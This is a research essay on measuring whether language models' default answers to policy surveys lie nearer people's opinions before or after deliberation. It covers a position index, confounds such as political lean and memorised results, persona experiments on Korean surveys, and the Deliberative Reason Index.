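The reason to use the Wasserstein distance is that survey answers have an order. Suppose every person answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends with "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount", the next option, and another always answers "not at all". Many common measures of difference treat the two models as equally wrong because neither ever gives the human answer. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second, which is how many steps each is from the human answer.

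The representativeness score turns this distance into a figure between 0 and 1 and averages it over the questions:

score = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's, and N is the number of options, not counting any refusal option. The largest possible distance on a scale of N options is N − 1, so a score of 1 means identical distributions, and 0 means that people all choose the option at one end and the model always chooses the one at the other. In the example, the near miss scores 0.67 and the far one scores 0. When the last option is a hedge such as "about the same", Santurkar and colleagues place it at the average of the other options.

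For a deliberative poll, a researcher computes the score once against the first survey and once against the last. The two scores can't differ by more than the scaled distance between the surveys, because moving from one survey to the other can't change a model's distance by more than the length of the move. If every participant's answer moved up one point on a 0–10 scale, the scores would differ by at most 0.1. Even a model that matched the last survey perfectly would score only slightly lower against the first, so small errors in the model's answers matter a lot.

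### The position index

The representativeness score gives two distances but not their direction. A model that is 2 points from both surveys might lie to the left of them, to the right, or somewhere unrelated to the shift. The position index is a new measure, meant for this comparison, that places a model along the line from the first survey to the last. For each question, let a be the average answer in the first survey, b the average in the last, and m the model's average answer:

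position index = Σ(m − a)(b − a) / Σ(b − a)²

The sums run over all the questions. The numerator multiplies the model's difference from the first survey by the opinion shift, so it grows when the model differs from the first survey in the direction people moved. The denominator is the sum of the squared shifts. The index is 0 for a model that matches the first survey and 1 for a model that matches the last.

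A value above 0.5 means that the model is nearer the last survey. This follows from comparing the two squared distances:

Σ(m − a)² − Σ(m − b)² = 2Σ(m − a)(b − a) − Σ(b − a)²

The left side is positive when the model is nearer to the last survey than to the first. The right side is positive when its first sum is more than half its second, which is the same as an index above 0.5. "Nearer" refers to straight-line distance, with each question as a dimension.

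Two cases on a 0–10 scale show how to read the index. Suppose people moved from 5 to 6 and the model answers 5.3. The index is 0.3 × 1 / 1² = 0.3, so the model's answer is three-tenths of the way from the first survey to the last, and nearer the first. Now suppose people moved from 4 to 4.6 and the model answers 9. The index is 5 × 0.6 / 0.6² = 8.3. The model's answer is 4.4 points from the last survey and 5 from the first, so it is nearer the last, but it is far beyond where the participants ended up. An index well above 1 or below 0 means that the model's answer matches at most the direction of the shift, not the participants' position.

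With several questions, a model can also be off to one side of the line. Suppose people moved from 5 to 6 on one question and stayed at 5 on another, and the model answers 6 and 9. The index is exactly 1, because the second question had no shift and drops out of the sum. But the model is 4 points away from people on that question. Researchers should therefore report the off-line distance beside the index. If t is the index, it is:

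off-line distance = √( Σ(m − a − t(b − a))² / n )

where n is the number of questions. In this example it comes to about 2.8 points, nearly three times the shift that the index is meant to measure. On a single question the off-line distance is always zero, so there the warning has to come from the index itself or from the plain distances.

The index is an average of the indices for each question, weighted by the squared shift, so a question on which people moved 3 points counts nine times as much as one on which they moved 1 point. This reduces the influence of small, unreliable shifts, but it lets one or two questions with large shifts dominate the result.

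Neumann and colleagues used a similar index for single questions. They had models rate claims as men, as women and from a neutral standpoint, then computed where the neutral answer lay between the women's average (0) and the men's (1). A neutral or average view should fall between the two, but in 80% of 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic it fell outside. Their reference points were the models' own simulations, not surveys of people, but the result suggests that real models will often have an index outside the range from 0 to 1.

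### A model that always gives the same answer

Because models tend to repeat one answer, the representativeness score can favour the last survey for the wrong reason. For example, a model might always answer 3 to a question with options from 1 to 5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Score of a model that always answers 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3 | 0.70 |
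| Last survey | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 3 | 0.775 |

In the first survey, people are on average 1.2 steps from the model's answer, so the model's score is 1 − 1.2/4 = 0.70. In the last survey the average distance is 0.9 steps, so the score is 0.775. The model looks closer to opinion after deliberation, even though the public's average answer did not change and the model's answer would have been the same whatever people discussed. The difference of 0.075 between the scores is also the largest that these two surveys allow. A model that reproduced the last survey perfectly would have the same difference, scoring 1 against that survey and 0.925 against the first.

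The opposite problem can also occur. A model that spreads its answers evenly over the options would match the first survey in the table perfectly. Many models answered this way once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the order of the options.

In the two Meta polls, the spread of opinions narrowed on most questions, even among the controls, who answered both surveys but did not deliberate. A model that always gives the same answer near the middle of people's opinions could therefore score higher against the controls' second survey than against their first.

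One safeguard is to report the differences in means and in spread alongside the Wasserstein distance, as Gong and colleagues do. Readers can then see whether a model got closer only because the human spread fell. Another is to score two dummy models, one that always picks the option nearest the first survey's average and one that picks every option equally often. A real model's advantage on the last survey means little unless it exceeds the dummies' advantage. Changes in spread don't affect the position index because it uses only means. In the example the two means are equal, so the index is undefined, which is correct when average opinion didn't change.

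### When opinion did not really move

Two surveys of the same people give different averages even if nobody deliberates in between. If the difference is pure noise, the labels "first" and "last" are interchangeable. Swapping them turns an index of t into 1 − t, so the index is equally likely to fall above or below 0.5. As the number of questions grows, it tends to 0.5 wherever the model lies. A reader could mistake this for a model halfway to deliberated opinion, but in this case the index contains no information about the model's position. If the model is far from both surveys, the index also varies widely before it settles, because its calculation divides by the small shifts between the surveys.

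Even when there is a real shift, noise pulls the index towards 0.5. If noise and the real shift contribute equally to the squared differences between the surveys, a model exactly at the last survey will have an index of about 0.75, and one exactly at the first survey about 0.25.

Neumann and colleagues faced a similar problem when two of their reference averages were equal. They recorded 0.5 if the neutral answer also matched those averages, and otherwise the difference in scale points. This let them complete the calculation, but in a deliberative poll, 0.5 could then mean either that the model's answer was midway between the two surveys or that average opinion had not shifted, so it is better to leave the question out.

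Researchers can address this problem by using only polls and questions on which participants moved clearly more than the control group, and by subtracting the control group's change from theirs. Choosing questions for their large shifts introduces another bias, because some will have shifted by chance. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the questions with a random half of the participants and computing the index with the other half. They should also recompute the index many times on resampled participants and report the range. If the range includes 0.5, they can't tell from that poll which survey the model is closer to.

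### A model that leans one way

A politically one-sided model will seem to resemble people after deliberation if opinion on every question in the comparison moved towards its side. Models are usually one-sided. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues compared eight models with American voters on 20 issues, and every model was much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The models, tested in November 2024, also had very similar slants on most of the 212 issues studied, so agreement among several models would not be independent evidence that they resemble people who have deliberated.

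The socially approved answers in an ordinary set of survey questions can all lean the same way politically. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) identifies the socially approved answer to each of nine questions from an American election survey and eight from an international one. On all 17, the approved answer was also the more left-leaning one. A model trained to give inoffensive answers would therefore appear consistently left-leaning on such questions. The paper reports both an unsigned distance and a signed gap, and only the signed gap shows whether a model errs towards the approved answer.

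The Dallas poll can be used to test the position index because participants moved left on some proposals and right on others. The table uses the six proposals from the section "How do people's opinions change when they deliberate?", three where opinion moved left and three where it moved right. The first- and last-survey figures are midpoints between the averages that Fishkin and colleagues reported for Democrats and Republicans. All three models are imaginary.

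| Imaginary model | Index, three left-moving proposals | Index, three right-moving proposals | Index, all six | Off-line distance, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the left-wing side every time (1 or 9) | 2.26 | −2.18 | −0.18 | 3.5 |
| Answers 5 to everything | −0.45 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.8 |
| Answers 1 to everything | 1.00 | 2.38 | 1.76 | 3.5 |

On proposals where opinion moved left between the surveys, the left-wing model looks like a participant who moved further left than the last survey. On proposals where opinion moved right, it is far to the left of the first survey. A comparison that used only the 2021 climate poll, where nearly every shift was towards more action, would show only the first, more flattering result. The model that answers 5 to everything gets no advantage from being moderate.

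The solution is to use equal numbers of questions on which opinion moved left and right, and to compute the index separately for each set. A model that resembles deliberators should score near 1 on both. Averaging the two scores gives a single figure that a model's constant lean to the left or right can't inflate much, but the separate scores are more informative.

The last row of the table shows that political balance isn't sufficient. Five of the six proposals lost support, so a model that answers 1 to every question has a positive index on both sets and exactly 1.00 on one of them. The set also needs proposals that gained support and proposals that lost it, in both political directions. That is hard to achieve with a few dozen questions, which is another reason to report the off-line distance. For the model that answered 1 throughout, it was 3.5 points, more than twice the average shift.

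### A model that has read the results

Many papers, press releases and news stories about deliberative polls report both surveys. A model trained on that text might reproduce the final survey from memory, even if it has no general tendency to answer as informed citizens do. The risk is highest when the prompt asks a model to predict what people think, but the poll's exact wording could also trigger recall in a default answer. The polls used most often in this research ran between 2017 and 2023, so their results were generally public when developers trained the models in use in 2026.

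Gong and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with ordinary surveys. Their survey came out in March 2023, seven months before GPT-4o-mini's training data ends, and OpenAI has not disclosed what that data contains. Ahnert and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding a survey on the 2025 German federal election. The developers of the Llama and OLMo models they used had released the training data or the models before the fieldwork began, so the training data could not have included the answers.

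A deliberative poll that finished after a model's training is the cleanest equivalent, but such polls are expensive and rare. A researcher who has to use an old poll can ask the model what the results were and set aside the questions it gets right. The researcher can also compare the model's index on widely reported questions with its index on questions that appear only in a data file. A clear drop on the obscure questions would suggest that the model had memorized the reported results. Wali and Tayyab tested their simulated voters with a briefing on an invented plant (see "When models play real participants, do they match the survey before, the survey after, or neither?").

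## Do a model's own answers lie nearer the first survey or the last?

A search up to early October 2026 found no study that asks a model, without giving it a persona, the questions from a deliberative poll and compares its answers with both surveys. Any answer is therefore an inference from other experiments. I think the answer depends on the topic. A typical model is probably nearer the last survey where deliberation moved people left, as on immigration, and nearer the first where it moved them right, as on new social spending.

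Several studies come close to the missing test. Wali and Tayyab put 72 of the 107 items in the Dallas survey to GPT-5.1 and 20 to each of four other models, but the models always answered as personas, and they did not assess whether the personas' starting answers matched people's. Hewitt and colleagues measured how users' opinions changed, not the models' own answers. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) surveys model agents before and after a simulated discussion. Jang and colleagues questioned a model without a persona, but used ordinary Korean surveys with no deliberation afterwards.

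The test would be easy to run. The Dallas data are free to use, and Hewitt and colleagues have published the data for their 65 proposals. Asking one model the 47 Dallas policy questions in four wordings, with the scale in both directions and 20 repeats of each, would take 7,520 queries, compared with the more than 340,000 that Wali and Tayyab ran.

### What a political lean predicts for each proposal

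Political lean is the best-documented trait of models' default answers. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku to write a short rationale on each policy in a set and then vote yes or no, without imitating any voter. On policies that divide experts, the votes were more often liberal than conservative, and the models favoured more immigration. Each policy also had a reworded version on which "yes" meant the opposite stance, to guard against models that tend to agree. The eight models in the *IssueBench* study wrote free text instead of voting, and they too were closer to Democratic than Republican voters.

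A model's lean to the left doesn't by itself determine which survey it is closer to. The table uses six Dallas proposals whose before-and-after averages appeared earlier. The public's rating is again the midpoint between the Democratic and Republican averages, which leaves out independents. A model is equally near both surveys if its rating is at the halfway point between the public's two ratings. The fifth column is for an imaginary model that answers exactly as the average Democrat did before deliberating.

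| Proposal | First survey | Last survey | Halfway point | Undeliberated Democrat | Nearer survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 5.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.3 | last |
| Keep DACA | 6.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 8.7 | last |
| Cut the corporate tax rate | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | last |
| Baby bonds | 4.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.8 | first |
| $15 minimum wage | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 8.3 | first |
| More generous Medicare for all | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 7.4 | first |

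The imaginary model's answer on the corporate tax almost perfectly matches the public's after deliberation, although the model has learned nothing from briefings or discussion. On an index where 0 is the public's position in the first survey and 1 is its position in the last, the model scores 1.24 on the three proposals where opinion moved left and −1.25 on the three where it moved right.

How strongly a model leans matters as well as which way. Opinion on DACA moved left, but a model that rates it 7 is still nearer the first survey, because the public started at 6.7. If a model leaned mildly left on everything, giving 3 to the refugee and corporate tax proposals and 7 to the other four, it would be nearer the last survey on only two of the six. A model that answered 5 to every question would also be nearer the last survey on two, but a different two: the minimum wage and Medicare, where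 the halfway point between the surveys is just above 5.

On most climate policy questions, a left-leaning model should be nearer the last survey, because participants in the 2021 poll almost always moved towards more action. Nuclear power is a likely exception. Democrats became more supportive of new plants when they deliberated, so a model that resembled Democrats who had not deliberated would be nearer the first survey.

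These predictions are best supported on immigration, where Fulay and colleagues observed the models' stance directly. On the other proposals, they rest on a general tendency seen mostly in models from 2024, which can mislead on a particular question. For example, the 2026 model that Jang and colleagues tested always put environmental protection ahead of economic growth, which looks like a left-wing answer, but it chose voluntary efforts over stronger penalties for polluters 82% of the time.

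### Moderation: eight Korean questions

Jang and colleagues took four policy questions from a 2025 national survey of 3,008 people about the environment and four from a national survey of 2,800 people about South Korea's low birth rate. They kept two contrasting options from each question's longer list. They asked GPT-6-sol each question 80 times with no persona, with the options in random order. They also asked it once for each of 640 personas with detailed life stories.

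The figures are the percentages that chose the first option.

| First option (and the alternative) | Korean public | No persona | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put environmental protection first (economic growth) | 68 | 100 | 90 |
| Stronger penalties and enforcement (voluntary efforts) | 54 | 18 | 43 |
| Prepare for floods and heat waves (expand renewables) | 70 | 1 | 97 |
| Develop solar and wind technology (recycling and waste) | 51 | 100 | 12 |
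| Flexible work for parents (higher parental-leave benefits) | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| More childcare support (better teaching, to cut private tuition) | 58 | 100 | 79 |
| Tax benefits for families (cash) | 56 | 0 | 11 |
| Easier home loans (more homes reserved for young families) | 53 | 49 | 98 |
| **Average gap from the public, in points** | | **41** | **31** |

Without a persona, GPT-6-sol gave the same answer at least 99 times in 100 on six of the eight questions. On all of them, the public's majority was between 51% and 70%. The model also sometimes sided with the minority. Most Koreans preferred preparing for floods to expanding renewables, and tax benefits to cash, but the model almost always chose the opposite.

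The model's answers vary far less than the public's, and deliberation doesn't narrow people's opinions to a comparable degree. The variance of a two-way choice is the share choosing one option times the share choosing the other. Across these questions it averages 0.238 for the public and 0.051 for the model, about four-fifths less. In the two Meta polls, Goyal and colleagues found that the spread of opinion shrank on some questions and grew on others, and in the 2023 poll disagreement rose on 9% of the questions.

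The Korean surveys have no second wave, so they can't show whether the model is nearer the first survey or the last. But they do illustrate why the answer would mean little for a model at the end of the scale, since it would depend almost entirely on which way people moved. Suppose Koreans had deliberated and moved 10 points towards the model's answer on every question. The model would then be nearer the last survey on seven of the eight questions, but still 32 points away on average. If people had moved 10 points the other way, it would be nearer the first survey on those seven.

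Part of this extremity comes from the format, because a forced choice between two options makes a person who slightly prefers flexible work look the same as one who insists on it. But adding a neutral option left the gap between GPT-6-sol's personas and the public about the same, at 32 points. Restoring the original questionnaire, in which people named their first and second choices from the full list, did not close the gap either, though it changed individual answers a great deal. On climate technology, 12% of personas preferred solar and wind to recycling in the two-way choice, and 94% did under the original format. On housing, the two-way question had forced personas to choose between options that few of them wanted. Under the original format, 98.8% put a third option, dedicated housing supply, among their top two, compared with 33.7% of people.

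Models look more moderate when they write. Röttger and colleagues gave eight models neutrally worded *IssueBench* requests, such as to write a blog post about an issue. Each model's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on between 55 and 76 of the 212 issues. GPT-4o mini consistently took one side on 111. Most readers would want some of this one-sidedness, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism, but the great majority are contested.

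Balanced text is still weak evidence that a model resembles deliberators, because an essay that gives equal space to both sides doesn't show whether its writer would rate a policy 3 or 7. Deliberators heard both sides and then gave ratings, many of them well away from the midpoint. In Dallas, Democrats on average went from supporting baby bonds to opposing them.

### Why repeated answers are not agreement

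The 100% figures are evidence only of how strongly the model favours an option under a given prompt, because all 80 answers came from one model with one set of parameters. Agreement among 80 citizens would be evidence that the option is acceptable from many positions, since each citizen brings different information and interests. Deliberation is supposed to encourage that kind of consensus.

The spread of a model's answers, unlike that of a public's, also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Jang and colleagues set it to 1 for the persona-free questions, which lets the answers vary. Fulay and colleagues set it to 0, where a model gives nearly the same reply each time, so repeating their questions would produce near-unanimous answers on any topic.

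Different models can also consistently give opposite answers. On housing, GPT-4.1-mini chose the homes reserved for young families essentially every time and GPT-6-luna chose easier loans every time, while GPT-6-sol split almost evenly. All three come from OpenAI. A model's consistency therefore doesn't show that it has found the answer people reach after weighing the arguments. Pooling the three would give 50% for easier loans, very close to the public's 53%, but that match would come from disagreement among three models and wouldn't be evidence of the range of views in Korea.

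In a deliberative poll, people arrive with different opinions, and researchers also ask whether those differences shrink. A model's default answer has no earlier disagreement to compare it with, so a low spread at one moment can't show whether the model converged. The comparison needs several respondents who could have disagreed.

Giving the model a persona, the usual approach, helped a little. Telling GPT-6-sol only that it was a Korean citizen reduced its gap from the public from 41 points to 39. The gap was 30 points when the persona also included sex, age, education and region, and 31 with a full life story. On some questions, such as the one about flood preparation, the personas just replaced one extreme with another.

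The personas also varied much less than people. On three environmental questions, Jang and colleagues compared pairs of respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region. Two real Koreans from the same group named the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time. Two GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time, and two GPT-4.1-mini personas 51% to 93%. Across all groups, people chose 25 to 36 different pairs of options per question, and GPT-6-sol's personas chose 12 to 19. Most disagreement among people is within demographic groups, and most of that disagreement was missing among the personas.

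The variation that remained among the personas often didn't match differences between real demographic groups. Where the Korean surveys showed one group favouring an option more than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Across six models, the average gap between personas and the Korean public ranged from 23 to 31 points. The gap was also large for American personas. GPT-6-sol's 256 American personas differed from Pew surveys by an average of 33 points, and on three of the five questions, at least 97% of them chose an option that 61% to 68% of Americans chose.

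### What models know, and whether it shows

People leave deliberation better informed than they arrived, so a model's answers might resemble their final answers because the model is also well informed. A model's knowledge of a policy question has at least three parts, and the evidence on them differs.

Models seem to know the political landscape better than most voters do. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommended a party to each of 6,022 German voters based on their policy preferences and priorities. For just under 70% of them, it chose the same party as a formula that matched voters to parties using experts' ratings of party positions.

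Models are less reliable about what the public thinks. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used daily predictions that models made during the 2024 American presidential campaign. All nine configurations they could analyse overstated how many voters viewed Kamala Harris favourably, by 10% to 40% compared with the polls. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller, at 5% to 10%, and whether they were too high or too low depended on the poll. Internet access did not correct the pattern. The models are now old, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's default answer as a neutral summary of public opinion.

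A larger study of everyday judgement suggests the same. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most people would. They scored each model on how often it shared the human majority's judgement and how often it predicted that judgement correctly. On the combined score, 25 of the models fell below the median person. Models gave different answers to the two questions only about 10% of the time, so it is hard to tell whether a model's default answer to a policy question is its own view or a guess at the common one.

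The third kind of knowledge is what experts think. In Fulay and colleagues' study, every model's default vote agreed with the experts on five topics with a settled expert consensus: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination.

We can't tell from that result whether knowledge produced the votes, since a left-leaning model would favour cutting emissions anyway. Free trade and genetically modified food are better evidence, because support for them is not an obviously left-wing position. After deliberating, Dallas participants in both parties warmed to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and participants in Tanzania moved towards economically orthodox policies. On questions where experts agree and deliberators hear from them, a model that follows expert opinion would probably lie nearer the last survey whatever its politics. Even then, its answers may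 not be consistent, because GPT-4o mini's support for policies on tariffs and genetically modified food varied with how they were phrased.

Experts agree on few of the questions in a deliberative poll. Fulay and colleagues listed the minimum wage and universal health care as contested policies, and the models defaulted to liberal positions on contested policies. Being well informed also isn't enough to lead people to the opinions they would reach by deliberating. Tanzanians who received the information without the discussion barely changed their views, so a model that knows the facts might resemble them just as easily as it resembles people who deliberated.

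Models can also fail to simulate a poll outcome that they report correctly when asked. When Jang and colleagues asked six models about the 2017 Shin-Kori panel, all six correctly answered that it had recommended resuming construction. But the agents that the researchers built from real respondents still ended up favouring a halt.

The Dallas survey could be used for a better test. Seven of its items measure political knowledge, and nine ask about factual claims related to the policies. Wali and Tayyab left out the first seven and asked only personas the other nine. Collecting a model's default answers to all sixteen, along with its policy ratings, would show whether it is closer to deliberators on facts than on policies.

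### Does reasoning change the answer?

Many current models can reason in writing before they answer, which somewhat resembles private deliberation. Jang and colleagues turned this feature off in all the models that played respondents in the Korean experiment, so the models gave their unanimous answers without it. A model that reasoned first might have answered differently, but studies of reasoning give little reason to expect its answers to move towards the last survey.

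In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason their way to positions that fit a given political profile. On American, European and Swiss data, this brought the models' answers closer to the profiles' opinions, though some bias remained. The training rewarded models for matching opinions a profile already had. This makes a model better at representing a particular person's views, but its default answers may not change.

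Prompting a model to reason, without extra training, has done less. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reports that when models had to justify their answers, their support for a policy fitted better with their own assessments of the arguments for and against it, but their answers did not seem to come closer to people's. Ahnert and colleagues also found no consistent gain from reasoning in their large comparison of survey methods. When Wali and Tayyab had Gemini 2.0 Flash reason step by step as a persona, its opinions no longer moved in the opposite direction to people's on any of the questions about the other party, but they still moved 5.7 times as far as people's did.

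In Fulay and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o generated 100 fictional American voters. In one condition, a model predicted how each voter would vote. In another, it estimated how much each voter would benefit from a "yes" and a "no" over the short and long term, and each vote went to the option with the higher total. When the long term counted most, votes on contested policies moved towards the model's own default position. Agreement with the default was 20 points higher than in the prediction condition for GPT-4o and 15 points higher for Claude Sonnet. On topics where experts agree, Claude Sonnet's votes moved 17 points towards the experts' position.

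So considering what was good for a voter mostly moved the models' answers toward policies they already favoured. Much of the change came from the fictional Republican and lower-income voters, while the Democrats' agreement with the models' defaults on contested policies fell slightly. In Dallas, by contrast, both parties moved a long way, Republicans on immigration and Democrats on spending. The fictional voters have no real opinions to check against, so the experiment can't show whether the models judged their interests well. It does suggest that having a model think longer about a question, with no one disagreeing, could leave it further from a deliberated public on the proposals where deliberators moved right.

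### Are models just giving the respectable answer?

People tell interviewers what sounds good, and models may do something similar. Training to avoid offensive output could make them favour the kind or inclusive option whatever their politics, so an apparent left-wing lean might be a habit of giving socially approved answers. On most survey questions the two explanations predict the same answer, because the approved option is usually the more left-leaning one. Chapala and colleagues give the example of a question about whether the government should spend more, less or the same to help people pay for health insurance, where "more" is the approved answer.

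Their experiments suggest that social approval accounts for some of the effect. They asked models to answer as personas and tried several ways of reducing the bias towards socially approved answers. Rewriting the questions in neutral language and asking what "this respondent" thinks, instead of what "you" think, brought two of the three models closer to real respondents' answers. The third-person wording alone reliably reduced the excess of approved answers for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. That wording shouldn't matter much if a model were only reporting a political position. Telling the model to be sincere or to think analytically did not consistently help. Most of the average improvements did not hold up when the researchers allowed for their small set of questions, and the results may not apply to models' default answers because the experiments used personas.

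Social approval explains the Korean results poorly. People can support either tax benefits or cash payments for families without embarrassment, and the same is true of flexible work and higher parental-leave benefits. Yet GPT-6-sol chose the same option every time.

The predictions about the 2024 candidates are also hard to explain as politeness. A tendency to sound positive about public figures would lead models to overstate the popularity of both, but they overstated Harris's much more. A partisan lean would produce that difference, but so would training text that covered her more favourably.

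Whether a model leans left or just gives the socially approved answer, its comparison with deliberators should come out mostly the same. Either kind of model would choose the generous answer, which is to admit refugees, keep DACA, raise the minimum wage and fund baby bonds. Deliberators in Dallas, after hearing about costs and then answering in confidence, became more generous on the first two and less generous on the others. Both kinds of model would therefore be nearer the last survey on immigration and nearer the first on the minimum wage and baby bonds.

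Researchers could separate a partisan lean from a pull towards the approved answer by using questions that divide the parties less. Chapala and colleagues found that attitudes to drug addiction and gender roles had an approved answer but only weakly divided left and right. The 21 Dallas proposals without extreme partisan division might include similar cases. A partisan lean has little effect on how a model rates such proposals, but a pull towards the approved answer should still affect its ratings.

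## Do models connect reasons to policy choices as deliberators do?

Two people can oppose the same road, one to protect a reef and the other to save money. A survey of policy ratings doesn't record that difference, so it can't show whether a model that matches deliberators' ratings shares their reasons. Researchers who study citizens' assemblies use the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure the link between reasons and policies, and a few of them have applied it to language models. The average model scores below people who have deliberated. No published study appears to score models against people's answers from before deliberation, so the index doesn't yet show whether models are closer to people before or after they deliberate.

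### How the index works

The index is based on the idea that people can disagree about what to do and still agree on which facts and values matter and how these bear on the options. Political theorists call this *meta-consensus*. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the main thing deliberation should produce, and the index is designed to detect signs of it in survey answers.

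One of their cases is a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia, on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Jurors sorted a list of statements, called considerations, from "most agree" to "most disagree". Surveys of this kind usually have 20 to 40 considerations, and this one included statements that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs and that the track gave quick access to remote areas. Jurors also ranked five policies, which ranged from closing the road to sealing it with bitumen. They did both in private, before and after deliberating.

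To compute the index, a researcher takes every possible pair of participants and calculates two correlations. One compares the pair's ratings of the considerations, and the other compares their policy rankings. Both run from −1, when two people put the items in opposite orders, to 1, when they put them in the same order. If the two correlations are equal, the pair are as alike in their reasons as in their policies. *The Deliberative Deficit* gives the formula:

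DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × Σ |r − p|

Here r is a pair's correlation on considerations, p is their correlation on policies, and the sum runs over all pairs.

Suppose three jurors answer a shortened survey with four considerations, rated from 1 (agree least) to 4 (agree most), and three policies.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No development in World Heritage areas | 4 | 3 | 1 |
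| Erosion from the track damages reefs | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| The track gives quick access to remote areas | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The track's main use is tourism | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *Policy ranking:* close / leave as it is / seal | 1 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 / 1 |

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ann and Cal | −0.8 | −1 | 0.2 |
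| Ben and Cal | −0.6 | −1 | 0.4 |

The gaps add up to 0.8, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 0.8 = 0.47. The real Queensland jury scored 0.49 after deliberating. This group of three scores well even though Cal wants the opposite of what Ann and Ben want, because his reasons differ from theirs about as much as his policy choices do.

If Cal keeps his ratings but ranks the policies as Ann and Ben do, all three want the road closed, but the gaps become 0.2, 1.8 and 1.6. The DRI drops to −1.4 because Cal's ranking no longer matches his reasons. The formula can give values as low as −3, although *The Deliberative Deficit* gives the range of the index as −1 to 1. Most groups score between 0 and 1, and random answers score close to 0.

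The index measures consistency, not which policies people support, so it can't replace the comparisons in the previous sections. Niemeyer and colleagues also compute a score for each person, using only the pairs that include them. If a model joined the original trio and gave exactly Cal's answers, it would score well, at 0.6, despite siding with the minority. If it combined Cal's ratings with Ann's ranking, it would score badly, at −2.6, despite backing the majority's policy.

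A group of copies of one person also gets a perfect DRI of 1. Three copies of Ann would agree on everything, so every gap would be zero. Human groups almost never answer identically, but groups of language models can come close.

### How deliberation changes people's scores

Niemeyer and colleagues computed the index for 19 forums, mostly citizens' juries and assemblies. The group's score rose in 16 of them, and deliberation raised the average participant's score by 0.113. The Queensland jury's score rose the most among the cases they describe, from −0.07 to 0.49. Its members had agreed on many considerations from the start but disagreed about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this disagreement to misleading claims by environmental and development campaigners, which had split people into camps that their underlying views didn't justify.

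The best evidence that deliberation itself caused such gains is a Swedish study, Uppsala Speaks. Two groups deliberated and improved substantially, while a control group that only answered the survey twice did not.

How organisers prepared the group mattered more than how long it met. Niemeyer and colleagues ranked each forum's preparation on a five-level scale. At the third level, organisers told participants how to behave, and at the fourth, participants wrote their own principles for the discussion. Each step up the scale added about 0.076 to the score. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones.

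The analysis covers only 387 of the 722 participants, plus 39 controls, and every forum was in a Western country. A score can also rise because dissenters leave. In one forum on climate change, the most sceptical participants walked out once they realised they would not prevail, and the group's score then improved. Many of the forums also asked participants for a joint recommendation, which deliberative polls do not.

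### Single models against people who had deliberated

Veri and Niemeyer's *Triage Against the Machine* was the first test of models on the index. This small study used questions about regulating human genome editing and concluded that AI "dramatically fails to match human deliberation".

In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2025), Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri ran a much larger test. They gave the surveys from 24 deliberations on 19 topics to 54 models without any special training, and compared the models' answers with 526 responses that people gave after deliberating. On average, the models scored 0.18 and the people scored 0.34. People scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases.

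The models' scores varied widely around the average. Of the 54 models, 23 consistently scored below people, and the other 31 did about as well as people when averaged across the cases. Larger, newer and reasoning models did not systematically score higher, so there is little reason to assume that models released since would do better. The result for the 31 is weaker than it sounds, because in some of the cases where models kept up, the human group scored unusually low.

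A model's score here appears to work like an individual's score in the trio above, with the model paired with each person in the case. If so, a low score means that the model's reasons and policy choices don't fit together the way those people's do. The model may still have a coherent position that the group doesn't share.

The study can't show whether models resemble people before or after deliberation, because all 526 human responses were collected after it. If people in the 24 cases gained as much as those in the 19 forums, they would have averaged roughly 0.23 before deliberating. The average model scored 0.18, which would be 0.05 below people before deliberation, compared with 0.16 below them afterward. However, a model's score depends on the people it is paired with. People answer less consistently before deliberation, so the model's score would probably fall too, and the gap could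 be wider or narrower than 0.05.

Anyone who can program could run the comparison with *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a free R package that includes human answers from before and after deliberation in 24 cases, along with the surveys and code that sends them to models. They would pair each model with the people's first answers, then with their last, and see where its score ranks among the individual human scores each time. The ranking is safer than the raw score because everyone's raw score tends to rise after deliberation.

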